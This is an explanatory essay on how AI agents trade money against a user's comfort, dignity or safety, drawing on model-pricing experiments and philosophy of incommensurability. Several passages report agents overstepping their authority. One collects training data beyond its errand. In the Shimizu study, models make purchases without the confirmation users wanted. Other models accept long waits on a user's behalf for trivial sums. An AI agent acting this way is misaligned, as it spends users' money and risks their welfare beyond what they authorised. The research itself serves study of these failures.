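# How AI agents should handle trade-offs that users regard as incommensurable or taboo

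## The decision an agent is asked to make

An AI agent is a program that carries out instructions given in ordinary language by searching, filling in forms, making payments and reporting back. A large language model usually chooses the steps. People use agents to book travel, shop and arrange appointments, and many of these tasks involve a choice between saving money and sparing the user some discomfort, embarrassment or danger. Secretaries and travel agents have long faced the same choices. These choices are delicate because some people believe that no sum of money is equivalent to an hour of pain or a loss of privacy, and some are offended when anyone tries to set one.

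Suppose a user recovering from a hip operation tells an agent to get them home cheaply. A coach costs €45 and takes 9 hours, but strangers would have to help the user to the toilet, and it arrives at an unstaffed stop at 2 a.m. A train costs €135, takes 4 hours and has booked assistance. The coach saves €90 and adds 5 hours, which would be €18 per extra hour if time were the only other difference. The agent has to book one of them with little guidance beyond the word "cheaply".

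This is a delegated decision, meaning a choice that a user has asked an agent to make and carry out for them. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* traces the idea of delegation to organisations, where one party lets another use some judgement within limits, and the one who delegates still bears the consequences. The journey home is a problem because the user never stated the limits.

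### Four reasons to hesitate

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, argues that whether a decision can be delegated depends on the structure of the choice, not on how important or personal it is. He notes that people already let software trade shares and drive cars, so high stakes cannot rule out delegation. He adds that if there were a correct answer about which job suits someone best, it would be absurd to ignore it because the matter is personal. In the case of the coach and the train, at least four different things could make an agent hesitate, and they call for different remedies.

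The agent may not know enough to decide. Suppose the user has said that they would happily take the coach if they could reach the toilet unaided, but never otherwise. They have also let the agent choose for them and do not mind discussing the subject. Then the agent can settle the matter by asking how their hip is. How sure the agent has to be depends on what could go wrong. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) compares someone who is fairly sure they turned off the kitchen lights, and can sensibly carry on to work, with someone who is unsure whether they left a baby in a closed car.

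Even if the agent knows every relevant fact and the train is plainly better by the user's own standards, it may not buy a €135 ticket when the user has set a limit of €100, because it lacks authority. Lawyers have long dealt with this problem among humans. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority from ostensible authority. The principal (the person for whom the agent acts) confers actual authority expressly or by implication. Ostensible authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party reasonably to believe that the agent has authority. "Get me home cheaply" expressly permits the agent to book a journey, but it is much less clear that it permits the agent to pay three times the lowest fare or to commit the user to being handled by strangers.

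*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) draws the same boundary for AI agents, with the example of an agent that goes beyond its errand to collect training data for the company behind its model. Pochampally and colleagues found that users often feel regret when an agent exceeds what they meant to authorise, even when the final output counts as a success (cited in Mittal, Neville and colleagues, *Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026).

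Hesitation can remain even with full knowledge and full permission. The user might understand both journeys completely and find that neither is better. The two might not be equally good either. If they were, taking €5 off the coach fare would make the coach the better option, but this user might be no nearer to choosing. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word. Other writers, including Chang, use it for things that lack a common unit of measurement. That is a weaker condition, since people can often rank two things without such a unit.

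A choice between incommensurable options is hard even when all the facts are known. In Chang's medical example, which involves no money and nothing offensive, a patient must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. Nobody else can overrule the patient on which hurts more, yet the patient may still judge that neither is less painful and that they are not equally painful. An agent with the patient's complete medical file would be no better placed to compare them. Philosophers disagree about whether such options are really incommensurable, and some attribute the difficulty to vague language or missing knowledge.

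Pricing the options can also offend a user who finds the choice easy. Suppose a user would take the train at any fare up to €500. The agent knows this, has permission to spend the money, and books the right ticket, but then reports that it valued the user's privacy in the toilet at more than €90. The user is insulted by the calculation, even though the booking was correct. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a person offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and notes that such an offer typically provokes indignation. Raz ties the indignation to incommensurability, because he thinks that only people who regard companionship and money as incommensurable are capable of companionship. But the train passenger ranks the two journeys without difficulty and still resents the sum, so a user can resent a price without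 regarding the options as incommensurable.

The original instruction may well leave the agent with all four problems at once. It matters which of them makes the decision difficult, because an agent that mistakes a hard choice for missing information will keep asking questions whose answers cannot help.

### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Only some prices offend people. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, explain the difference with the idea of a sacred value, which a community treats as beyond comparison or exchange with ordinary goods. Sacred values need not be religious; the paper's examples include racial equality and, for radical libertarians, individual autonomy.

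A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as when someone pays a cleaner or spends more on a larger hotel room. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good, usually money, as when someone buys a neighbour's vote. In a tragic trade-off, both sides are sacred. Tetlock and colleagues describe a hospital with one liver and two dying boys. Families face milder versions at home, such as whether someone should stay with an unsteady father in the bathroom, which would protect him from a fall but take away his privacy.

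The journey home could be a routine, taboo or tragic trade-off, and the agent sees the same two fares in each case. If the user regards a stranger's help as a nuisance, taking the coach is a routine saving. If the user thinks bodily privacy is not for sale, that saving is taboo. If the user needs the €90 for the month's medicines, safety is at stake in both options and the choice is tragic.

People's reactions to a trade-off also depend on how it is described. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who respond to a taboo trade-off with outrage often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Communities also differ in which trade-offs they consider taboo. In experiments by Tetlock and colleagues, libertarian students hardly objected to exchanges that outraged others.

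They also hold that merely weighing a sacred value against money damages it ("to compare is to destroy"). If so, an agent that calculates the trade-off and then books the train is still open to the objection. They stress, too, that calling a value sacred expresses a stated preference, which people's choices may contradict. An agent can see from a history of cheap coach bookings how the user has chosen, but it can't infer that the user would accept hearing those choices described as sales of their dignity.

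### What is peculiar to comfort, dignity and safety

Comfort is the easiest of the three to price, and people readily pay for legroom. Discomfort has an intensity and a duration, so an agent can at least try to estimate it. But a flat €18 an hour describes the coach poorly, because the ninth hour in a seat with a healing hip is probably worse than the first. Chang holds that people have authority, within some margin of error, over how things feel to them. An agent may predict the user's pain from what other hip patients report, but it has to revise the prediction if the user disagrees.

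Most people who get off a coach at an unstaffed stop at 2 a.m. reach home without incident, but the coach raises the chance that this user falls with nobody near. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises the chance of a serious fall by 1 in 1,000. An agent that chooses the coach and sets the entire €90 saving against that risk is treating a serious fall as a loss of less than €90 ÷ 0.001, or €90,000. If the added risk is 1 in 100, the limit drops to €9,000. The user might reject both figures but will probably never have occasion to, because on the first assumption the extra risk causes no serious fall in 999 journeys out of 1,000. An agent could therefore undervalue safety for years without a complaint.

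Dignity depends on how other people treat the user and on whether the user agreed to it. A railway assistant whom the user booked and a fellow passenger whom the driver asked for a favour may give exactly the same physical help, so counting the minutes of help would miss the difference in dignity. The agent's own conduct can also affect dignity. Asking what a softer seat is worth does not change the user's comfort, but asking what it would take for them to put up with a stranger in the toilet may itself be a small humiliation.

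### What delegation changes

People who buy their own tickets can compare the coach with the train and know what they are giving up, but a user who delegates the purchase may see only a confirmation for a €45 coach ticket. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, point out that a single instruction can lead an agent to spend money and contact outside services before the user sees any result. Mittal and colleagues add that people who delegate a task also hand over considerable discretion about how to do it, because short instructions leave most of that open. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The choice between coach and train is a detail missing from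 the instruction, but it also has a real-world side effect, since booking the coach commits the user to a nine-hour journey.

Designers also can't count on users to catch a bad trade. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents to rate various failures, and the users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about described scenarios, not a test of what users actually caught. The researchers also drew the failures from posts in eight Reddit communities, three of them centred on coding and none on travel. In travel, users would plausibly notice the option the agent chose but miss the alternative. A user who gets off a coach at 2 a.m. knows they took a coach, but may never learn that a train with assistance was available for €90 more.

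Travel is also the area of life that people most want to automate, out of nine covered in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. About 21% of the answers on travel favoured handing over the entire task. Across all areas, people who expected to save money wanted somewhat more automation, which suggests that users will often ask agents to do things "cheaply". Some respondents wanted to check the agent's work before anything became final. One, for example, wanted an agent arranging appointments to "ask for my approval before confirming." It is hard to say how common that wish is. Only about 9% of the usable written answers explicitly kept review, approval or a final say for the human, but the question was how the AI should do the task, so people who took approval for granted had no particular reason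 to mention it.

When the agent books, it puts a value on the difference between the two trips, whatever its designers intended. An exchange rate is the amount of money treated as making up for one unit of lost comfort, dignity or safety. If the agent books the coach, it treats €90 as enough to make up for the five more hours, the strangers' help and the empty stop together. If it books the train, it treats €90 as too little. Either booking implies a limit on one side of the exchange rate, but not the exact rate. A program that always picks the lowest fare gives comfort a value of zero, even if the programmer thought of it as a sorting rule. Language models have no neutral setting either. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on decisions made for a user between money and waiting, walking, hunger or pain, and the sums they accepted varied widely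 from model to model.

### Compute, refuse or defer

An agent at this point can do three things. One is to compute, which means weighing the options and acting on the result. Computing does not favour the coach. An agent that gives heavy weight to strangers' help and therefore books the train has computed just as much as one that ignores that help.

An agent refuses when it declines to weigh the values or to carry out the exchange. It might tell the user that it will not put a price on their privacy, or it might decline to book the coach and leave the user free to book it. Refusing to trade dignity for money can still cost the user money. An agent that books the train for this reason spends €90 of the user's funds to avoid the trade.

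An agent defers when it hands the decision back to the user before acting, for instance by sending both journeys and waiting for a reply. An agent that books the coach and then mentions a right to cancel has not deferred, because it has already acted. An agent that asks whether the user can climb the coach steps, but means to make the choice itself, has not deferred either. An agent may do more than one of these things within one errand. It could, for example, compute which of several trains is the best value and defer the choice between train and coach.

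## The prices language models put on a user's discomfort

Researchers usually have to infer an agent's exchange rate between money and a user's discomfort. They make the agent a series of offers and note where its answer changes from no to yes. Cedro and colleagues did this in 2025 with six models. Developers have since replaced all six, so the figures no longer describe what an agent would do today. Later researchers have reused the method, but nobody seems to have repeated the tests of hunger and pain on newer models.

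### Waiting, walking, hunger and pain

Each prompt told the model that it was an assistant making decisions for a user. In the waiting scenario, the user has just arrived at an appointment they have already paid for, and can get part of the money back by starting later. They have no other plans that day and can sit in a waiting room with snacks and a toilet. In the walking scenario, the user can get the refund by walking to another address in the city. In the hunger scenario, a food delivery would arrive late to a user who has nothing to eat at home and can't shop until the next day. In the pain scenario, the user can earn money in a social science experiment by taking an electric shock that is painful but not dangerous. The shock's strength is given as a percentage, where 100% is the limit the user said they would not want to exceed.

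The offers ran from €0.10 to €1,000. Cedro and colleagues made each one five times, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. They then fitted a curve to the answers and defined the price of an inconvenience as the sum that the model would accept half the time. If a model took €4 in one run out of five and €7 in four out of five, for example, its price would lie somewhere between the two. They found these prices:

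| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | refused every offer |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

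The highest price for an hour's wait is more than fifty times the lowest, but still below the €18 per extra hour that the coach would save the user with the healing hip. If the five extra hours had been the only drawback, and their price had been five times that of one hour, all six models would have booked the coach.

The prices follow some recognisable patterns. Five of the six models priced a 5 km walk about the same as an hour's wait, and walking that far takes about an hour. Five also priced an hour without food higher than an hour's wait. Their prices for pain varied much more. Llama and DeepSeek priced any shock up to roughly two-thirds of the user's limit at about €1, while GPT-4o's price for a shock at half the limit was almost €149. Claude priced that shock lower than an hour's wait, which may be less strange than it looks because the prompt does not specify how long the shock lasts.

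Mixtral turned down every sum offered for the shock at half of tolerance, but the test stopped at €1,000. The result therefore doesn't show whether Mixtral has a very high exchange rate, and might have accepted €2,000, or would have refused at any price.

Cedro and colleagues took the idea of a half-the-time threshold from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, models played for points, and the prompt assigned pain or pleasure to the model itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave up points in at least one test once the stated pain or pleasure became intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity. Keeling and colleagues were interested in whether models might be sentient, and their results don't show what price a model would put on someone else's pain.

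### Erratic answers

Some of the answers would be unacceptable from a human assistant. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1, and Cedro and colleagues also report a case of a ten-hour wait for €1. Mixtral, by contrast, declined €1,000 for a 10 km walk.

Each model also turned down money that came with no inconvenience, such as €1,000 to wait 0 minutes, in at least one scenario. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that the offer looked suspicious. People distrust free money too, and an assistant that received such a message in real life would have some reason to suspect fraud. It is harder to excuse DeepSeek and Llama for tending, in one scenario each, to reject rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting sums close to them.

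Cedro and colleagues then varied the waiting prompt in ten ways. Translating it usually raised the price. Llama's price rose from €0.96 in English to €6.14 in French and more than €1,000 in Chinese, and Mixtral's rose from €7.95 to more than €1,000 in both Dutch and Chinese. The cost of living doesn't explain this pattern well. When the user wrote in the first person, GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49, but Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. This version also had the user ask for help with the decision instead of leaving it to the assistant, so it changed more than the grammar. While debugging, the researchers also found an offer that Gemini accepted or rejected depending on a single space in the prompt.

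Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their choices more sensible in some respects. Five of the six became less likely to reject free money, and DeepSeek and Mixtral mostly stopped rejecting round sums. But reasoning also lowered the price all six put on an hour's wait. The drop was slight for Llama and Claude, while Mixtral's price fell from €7.95 to €0.55. A designer who adds a reasoning step to make an agent more reliable may also make it more likely to accept a wait on the user's behalf for less money.

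Each of these prompts ended with an instruction to answer yes or no. A human assistant who received such an offer could call the user, or at least ask whether they were in a hurry. The models could do neither, so the study could not show whether any of them would have asked. Cedro and colleagues suggest that short follow-up questions might improve the results.

### Newer models and the user's country

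Several of the same researchers have since tried the waiting offer on five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026, *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*). They offered between $1 and $25 for a 60-minute delay and changed only the user's country, across 193 countries.

The models still disagreed. For users in European countries, the average price ranged from $6.30 with GLM to $20.70 with Claude. That spread is much narrower than in 2025, but the researchers counted any price above $25 as $25 and any below $1 as $1, which may account for some of the narrowing. The wording of the prompt also still mattered. Under one paraphrase, Mistral Large 3 priced an hour at $25 in every country, while its averages by continent under the other two wordings were between $9 and $18.

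On average, the five models set the highest price for Europeans and the lowest for Africans. GLM's averages were $6.30 for Europe and $1.10 for Africa. Average income accounted for more than 80% of the variation between countries in the prices from GLM and DeepSeek, which suggests that these two models price an hour roughly according to what people in each country earn in that time. Economists often value time this way. But an agent that does so will make a user in a poor country wait in exchange for a sum it would reject for a user in a rich country, even if both dislike waiting equally. The paper takes no position on whether that is fair.

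### Choosing between hotel rooms

Comfort is usually sold together with other things. A hotel room, for example, also comes with a view, a minibar and cancellation terms. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) therefore inferred the prices that models put on each feature from choices between whole rooms. They took the features from a 2015 survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel by Masiero and colleagues, with prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The features combine into 480 different rooms, which they paired at random to make 240 choices. For each choice, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to pick room A or room B for the user.

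To get from choices to prices, the researchers used a standard tool of economics called a choice model. It gives each room a score, U, to which every feature adds a fixed amount and from which every dollar of the price subtracts a fixed amount. The probability of choosing room A is then

P(A) = exp(U_A) / (exp(U_A) + exp(U_B)),

so two rooms with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and the better room's chance grows with its lead. A computer looks for the amounts that best reproduce the 240 actual choices. The willingness to pay for a feature is the price increase that would exactly cancel its effect on the score. For GPT-4o, access to the hotel's club adds about 7.4 to a room's score and each extra HK$100 takes away about 0.55. Club access is therefore worth about 7.4 ÷ 0.55 × HK$100, or roughly HK$1,350.

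The guests in the 2015 survey valued it at HK$437. All three models paid more than people for the club and for the right to cancel, but less for the view:

| Willingness to pay (HK$) | Surveyed guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |

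These figures are less exact than they look. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so Llama's values for the club and for cancellation exceed any price difference in the test. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the two rooms, Llama's value for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 and GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365. Gemini's values were the most stable of the three. The researchers also tested several smaller models but left them out, partly because these often picked whichever room came first.

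A hotel could influence the result by writing more about a feature. When the researchers cut the prompt's explanation that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, the value of club access fell by nearly half on average for all three models. When they added sunsets and celebrities' boats to the description of the harbour view, its value almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Some of this is reasonable, since breakfast is worth something and sunsets improve a view. The experiment changed both the content and the length of the descriptions, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from length alone. Either way, a coach company that describes its reclining seats at length might have an advantage over a railway that mentions booked assistance in two words.

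Information about the user moved the prices even further. In one version, the user was a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible". Gemini 3.1 Pro then always took the cheapest room, and the other two models did so more than 95% of the time. This was arguably obedience, since the instruction asked for the lowest possible spending. But the smallest step between two prices was HK$400, or about $52, so the test did not show whether Gemini would have spent an extra $5 on the student's behalf. Similarly, an agent told to get a user home "cheaply" may treat a preference for saving money as an order to ignore everything else.

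When the instructions instead said that the user was on a business trip and the company wanted them to be as comfortable as possible, Gemini's implied value for club access rose to HK$92,562. This was far more than any room cost, and it means that price had almost stopped affecting the choice. After three examples of past bookings in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the models' implied value for club access was 6 to 10 times as high as before.

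*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) ran a larger test with 28 models and 3,600 choices among real New York hotels. Five of the models nearly always chose the first hotel listed. For 20 of the other 23, the paper could estimate what one extra point on a ten-point guest rating was worth, at a reference price of $250 a night. The estimates ranged from $68 to $1,071. On identical tasks, one model booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and another at $393.

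Kireyev found that more capable models chose more consistently, but their preferences did not lean in any common direction. The differences are large even within one family. GPT-5.4 paid $107 for a rating point, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini paid $222, and the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, paid $500. A company that switches its booking agent to a smaller version to save on computing could therefore spend more of its customers' money on hotels. As with waiting, step-by-step reasoning made the models thriftier. It lowered the value of a rating point in all five models for which Kireyev could make the comparison, in one case from $1,020 to $147.

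Consistency has some value. If an agent prefers the train to the coach, the coach to a flight and the flight to the train, a seller can keep charging it a little to switch from one to the next. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) warns of this danger and argues that a model can be capable of reasoning and still choose incoherently. But even a coherent agent could have preferences that differ from the user's, and choices are imperfect evidence of what anyone values.

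### How close the prices come to human ones

Cedro and colleagues did not test their offers on people, so we can't tell from their study whether €5.32 for an hour is low. The nearest comparison comes from transport research. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) asked GPT-4o to play a driver and rank 13 routes that differed in time, cost and the presence of trucks. They varied the driver's income, age and purpose of travel. On average, GPT-4o valued travel time much as people had in an earlier survey with the same design, but its valuations changed less with the driver's circumstances, especially income.

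Studies of parking give a similar result. In *Utilizing large language models to simulate parking search* (Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf, 2025), a model chose between parking places and then decided when to stop looking for a better one. According to a summary by HeiGIT, their institute, the model weighed fees against search time and eventually stopped searching. It tended to stop sooner when it played an older driver. In a second HeiGIT paper, *Simulating Parking Choices Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o Mini gave more weight to a short walk when it played older people. An agent that worked this way might spare a 75-year-old a long walk without being told to, but it would do the same for a 75-year-old who likes walking. In both lines of research the model plays the traveller, and an agent that decides for someone else might behave differently.

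In other cases, the models spend far more than people. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), models advised a household on whether to vote to pay for cleaner water. For the smallest improvement to the local watershed, the votes implied a value of $1,155 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with an average of $316 in a survey of people. The comparison is approximate, partly because the people surveyed lived in watersheds of various sizes. These two models are among the newest in any such study, and they could reason freely before voting, but they still had to vote yes or no. All 20 of Kireyev's models also paid more for a rating point than people did in the studies he reviewed, where the highest figure was about $61.

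GPT-4o was tested in several of these studies, and its prices seem inconsistent. It would let a user wait an hour in exchange for €5.32, yet it would pay about $175 a night for breakfast and cocktails in a hotel club. This is possibly because the first experiment offered money for accepting discomfort, while the second involved spending money on comfort. If this difference matters, an agent might book the coach when a website advertises "save €90 by coach", but the train when it advertises "add booked assistance for €90", even though the journeys and fares are the same. This is a conjecture, because the two experiments also differed in almost everything else, and none of these studies tested the same model on both versions of the same choice.

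Models can also exaggerate small differences. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and a group of people the same choices in an online shop. Price changed people's chance of choosing a product by about 9 percentage points, and ratings changed it by about 5. Cues of this kind shifted some models' choices by more than 90 points. An agent that nearly always takes the cheaper of two similar products may look decisive even though people would have split between them.

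Even an agent whose prices matched the human average could be wrong for individual users. Some hotel guests would pay a great deal for a harbour view and others nothing, so valuing the view at the average price would be wrong for both groups. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, warn that when many people rely on a few similar models, their purchases may reflect less of the variety in human tastes.

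### Whether a model would ask first

Every test described so far of the price of waiting, hunger or pain forced the model to answer. The closest study that let models defer, *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), had 16 models shop online for clothes and hotels. Each model could buy the item, ask the user to clarify, or stop. Fifteen people read the same cases as if they were the user and marked how far they would let the agent go without checking with them.

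These people wanted the agent to confirm first in half of the cases, but the models did so in only 4%. Even when the item suited the user, the price was normal and the purchase was returnable, 37 of 63 human judgements were against buying automatically. When product information was missing or contradictory on the point the user cared about, the model had flagged the problem in 60% of the purchases it made.

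The prompt explains part of the gap. It said that the user did not want to be disturbed unless necessary, and that a recommendation alone would leave the task unfinished. Under more cautious instructions, the models held back much more. They asked in 32% of cases after Shimizu and colleagues gave them a short list of rules for when a particular person wanted to be consulted. So the models can ask, but a prompt that stresses finishing the job may make them less likely to.

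The same study suggests that models treat a spending limit as a cutoff. Under the more permissive instructions, they bought at least 91% of the time whether the item cost an eighth of the user's limit or nine-tenths of it. When the price was 20% above the limit, they almost never bought. That drop suits a user whose limit is firm, but a user who names a high limit "just in case" should expect the agent to spend up to it readily.

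None of the people receiving these purchases risked going hungry or getting hurt, and Shimizu and colleagues did not vary how much discomfort a saving would cause. It remains unknown whether a model that buys a hoodie without asking would also book a nine-hour coach journey for someone with a healing hip without asking.

### Dignity and safety

No published study appears to measure how much money a model would accept for a loss of the user's dignity or a greater risk of injury. The questions about electric shocks come closest, but the prompt stated that the shocks were not dangerous.

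*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024), the most relevant work on dignity, tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot notice it at all. They explained dignity correctly when a question named it, but nearly always missed it when a scenario only implied that someone's dignity was at stake. The study used few scenarios and chatbots from 2024, so current models may do better. The distinction is still useful because a user who asks for a cheap ticket does not mention dignity, and an agent that fails to notice it will in effect give it no weight.

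Safety research also tests whether models recognize hazards. *ShoppingComp* (2025) gives shopping models questions that involve a hidden product hazard and checks whether the answer deals with it. A model could pass this test by warning the user about a dangerous product, yet accept a slightly riskier product in another case to save €20.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares models' judgements with people's on controversial moral trade-offs between patients. People were willing to let considerations such as dependent children offset a patient's record of serious crimes, but models often refused. Some models therefore seem to treat certain considerations as decisive where people would weigh them. These cases set serious values against each other without involving money, so they are closer to tragic trade-offs than to taboo ones.

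Existing methods could fill this gap. A researcher could keep the coach journey the same, including the strangers at the toilet door and the empty stop at 2 a.m., and raise the saving in steps from €5 to €1,000. The researcher would have to let the model ask the user instead of booking, and repeat the test in several wordings and languages because the 2025 prices changed so easily.

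## Is there a right exchange rate between money and comfort, dignity or safety?

Cedro and colleagues could measure how much money a model would accept for an hour's wait, but they had no correct answer to compare it with. Comparing it with the prices people would accept only partly solves this problem, because people can be wrong about what suits them. Some philosophers argue that certain choices have no correct exchange rate at all.

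### A coach that costs €5 less

Suppose the user with the healing hip has thought carefully about the €45 coach and the €135 train, and neither seems better overall. The agent then finds a voucher that cuts the coach fare to €40, but the user is still torn. If the two journeys had been equally good, the voucher would have made the coach the better choice.

Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it a general form, which for the journey home looks like this:

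1. The coach at €45 is neither better nor worse than the train.
2. The coach at €40 is better than the coach at €45.
3. The coach at €40 is not better than the train.
4. So the coach at €45 is not better than the train, not worse than it, and not equally good.

The last step relies on the rule that if two things are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. So if the €45 coach and the train were equally good, the €40 coach would be better than the train, which contradicts premise 3.

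Every comparison in the argument has to be about the same thing, here how well each journey suits the user overall. The coach is clearly cheaper and the train clearly more comfortable. If a user says "cheaply" and means "at the lowest possible fare", the choice is easy because only the price counts.

The €5 figure is arbitrary. Suppose the user would definitely choose the train if the coach saved less than €30, and definitely choose the coach if it saved more than €250. Between those sums, a few euros more or less would not decide the choice. A single price, like those the tests assigned to language models, would be more precise than this user's own judgement.

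### What the hesitation could mean

Premise 2 is hard to doubt, but the other two depend on the user's judgement, which may be mistaken. Someone who lifts two suitcases may be unable to tell which is heavier. If they take a sock out of one and lift both again, they probably still can't tell, but the weights are comparable all the same. According to the epistemic view, one of the journeys is likewise better for the user, or the two are exactly equal, and the user doesn't know which.

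A critic of the epistemic view can object that scales would settle the question about the suitcases, whereas nobody can describe a measurement that would settle the question about the journeys. The user already knows the fares, the hours and the help they would need. This objection is fair, but it does not refute the view, because its defenders allow that the missing knowledge may be impossible to get. Better evidence against it would be a user who remained torn even when the coach was free and came with €200 in cash, since it would then be harder to believe that they had merely overlooked a slight difference. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines versions of the argument that replace the small improvement with a huge one.

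If the epistemic view is right, an agent could in principle know better than the user which journey to book. It might have records of how thousands of hip patients felt after long coach journeys, but those records wouldn't include how much €90 matters to this user.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue from the logic of language that there is always a fact to know. They defend a principle about words such as "better", "longer" and "healthier". For "better", the principle is that if two things can be ranked for goodness at all, one is at least as good as the other. If this is right and premise 2 is true, premises 1 and 3 cannot both be true.

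The case against incomparability rests on inferences that seem plainly valid. For example, if the train is a good way for this user to get home and the coach is not, it seems to follow that the train is better. Someone who believes in incomparable options must either accept that this inference can fail or explain why it never happens that one of two incomparable options is good and the other is not. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that start from this inference, so the dispute remains open.

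Dorr and colleagues insist that words keep the same sense throughout. A seminar and Fifth Avenue are both long, but one is long in time and the other in distance, so the fact that neither is longer is not an objection. Similarly, a user who says the coach is better for the budget and the train is better for the hip has not given a counterexample.

Their principle implies that if the train is better when the coach saves €1, the coach is better when it saves €1,000, and the two are comparable at every sum in between, then the coach must stop being worse at some exact sum, down to the cent. That sum would be the right exchange rate for this journey, even if nobody could find it. But comparability does not guarantee that every loss has a price. If the train were better however much the coach saved, the two would still be comparable, and no sum would make up for the difference.

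An exact switching point sounds as odd as the claim that losing one particular hair makes a man bald, and the philosopher John Broome thinks the two cases are alike. He thinks "better" has borderline cases that more facts about the coach would not settle, just as counting hairs would not settle whether a borderline case is bald. The claim that the coach is better is false if the journeys are incommensurable, but neither true nor false if "better" is merely vague here.

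Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. By what he calls the collapsing principle, if it is false that the train is better, and not false that the coach is better, then the coach is better. Suppose the journeys are incommensurable at a saving of €90, and the saving grows until the coach is clearly better. If the border between the zone where they are incommensurable and the zone where the coach is better is blurred, there are sums at which it is false that the train is better, but neither true nor false that the coach is. By the collapsing principle, the coach is better at all of those sums, so the border can't be blurred. Broome thinks that "better" obviously does have blurred borders, and he concludes that there is no incommensurable zone.

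The argument depends on the principle, and several philosophers have offered counterexamples to that principle. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on Broome's conclusion and describes a formal model that allows both incommensurability and vagueness. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes a more modest claim that survives these objections: the user's judgements fit vagueness just as well as incomparability, so the small improvement argument can't by itself establish that two options are incomparable.

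Raz, who used the argument to compare a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, takes the judgements at face value. He thinks no ranking of such options exists, so further thought cannot uncover one. He holds that the person has good reasons for each option, and that those reasons justify choosing either. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimisation, which requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative, from maximisation, which only requires it to be no worse than any alternative. Optimisation would leave the user with no justified way to get home, while maximisation allows both.

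An agent that is permitted to choose either option can lose its user money if it keeps looking for deals. Suppose it holds a refundable €135 train ticket and swaps it for a €45 coach ticket, because the coach is no worse. The next day it swaps back to the same train, now at €140, because a €5 rise has not made the train worse than the coach. Each swap was permissible, but the user has paid €5 more for the train they already had. Broome argues that someone who chose the coach over the €135 train has already decided against any worse version of that train, and should stick to the coach unless they disown the earlier choice. Chang thinks that people can create a new reason to stay with an option by committing themselves to it. On either view, the agent has to remember earlier choices when it rebooks.

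### Easy cases and the fourth relation

Some trade-offs between comfort and money are easy. If the coach took one minute longer than the train but saved the user €10,000 and was otherwise identical, the coach would plainly be better. If it instead saved €1 and left the user in pain for a month, the train would plainly be better. Money and comfort therefore can't be incomparable as whole categories, and at most some particular amounts of them are. Chang has long used such extreme cases, and argued in a doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, that no two bearers of value are incomparable.

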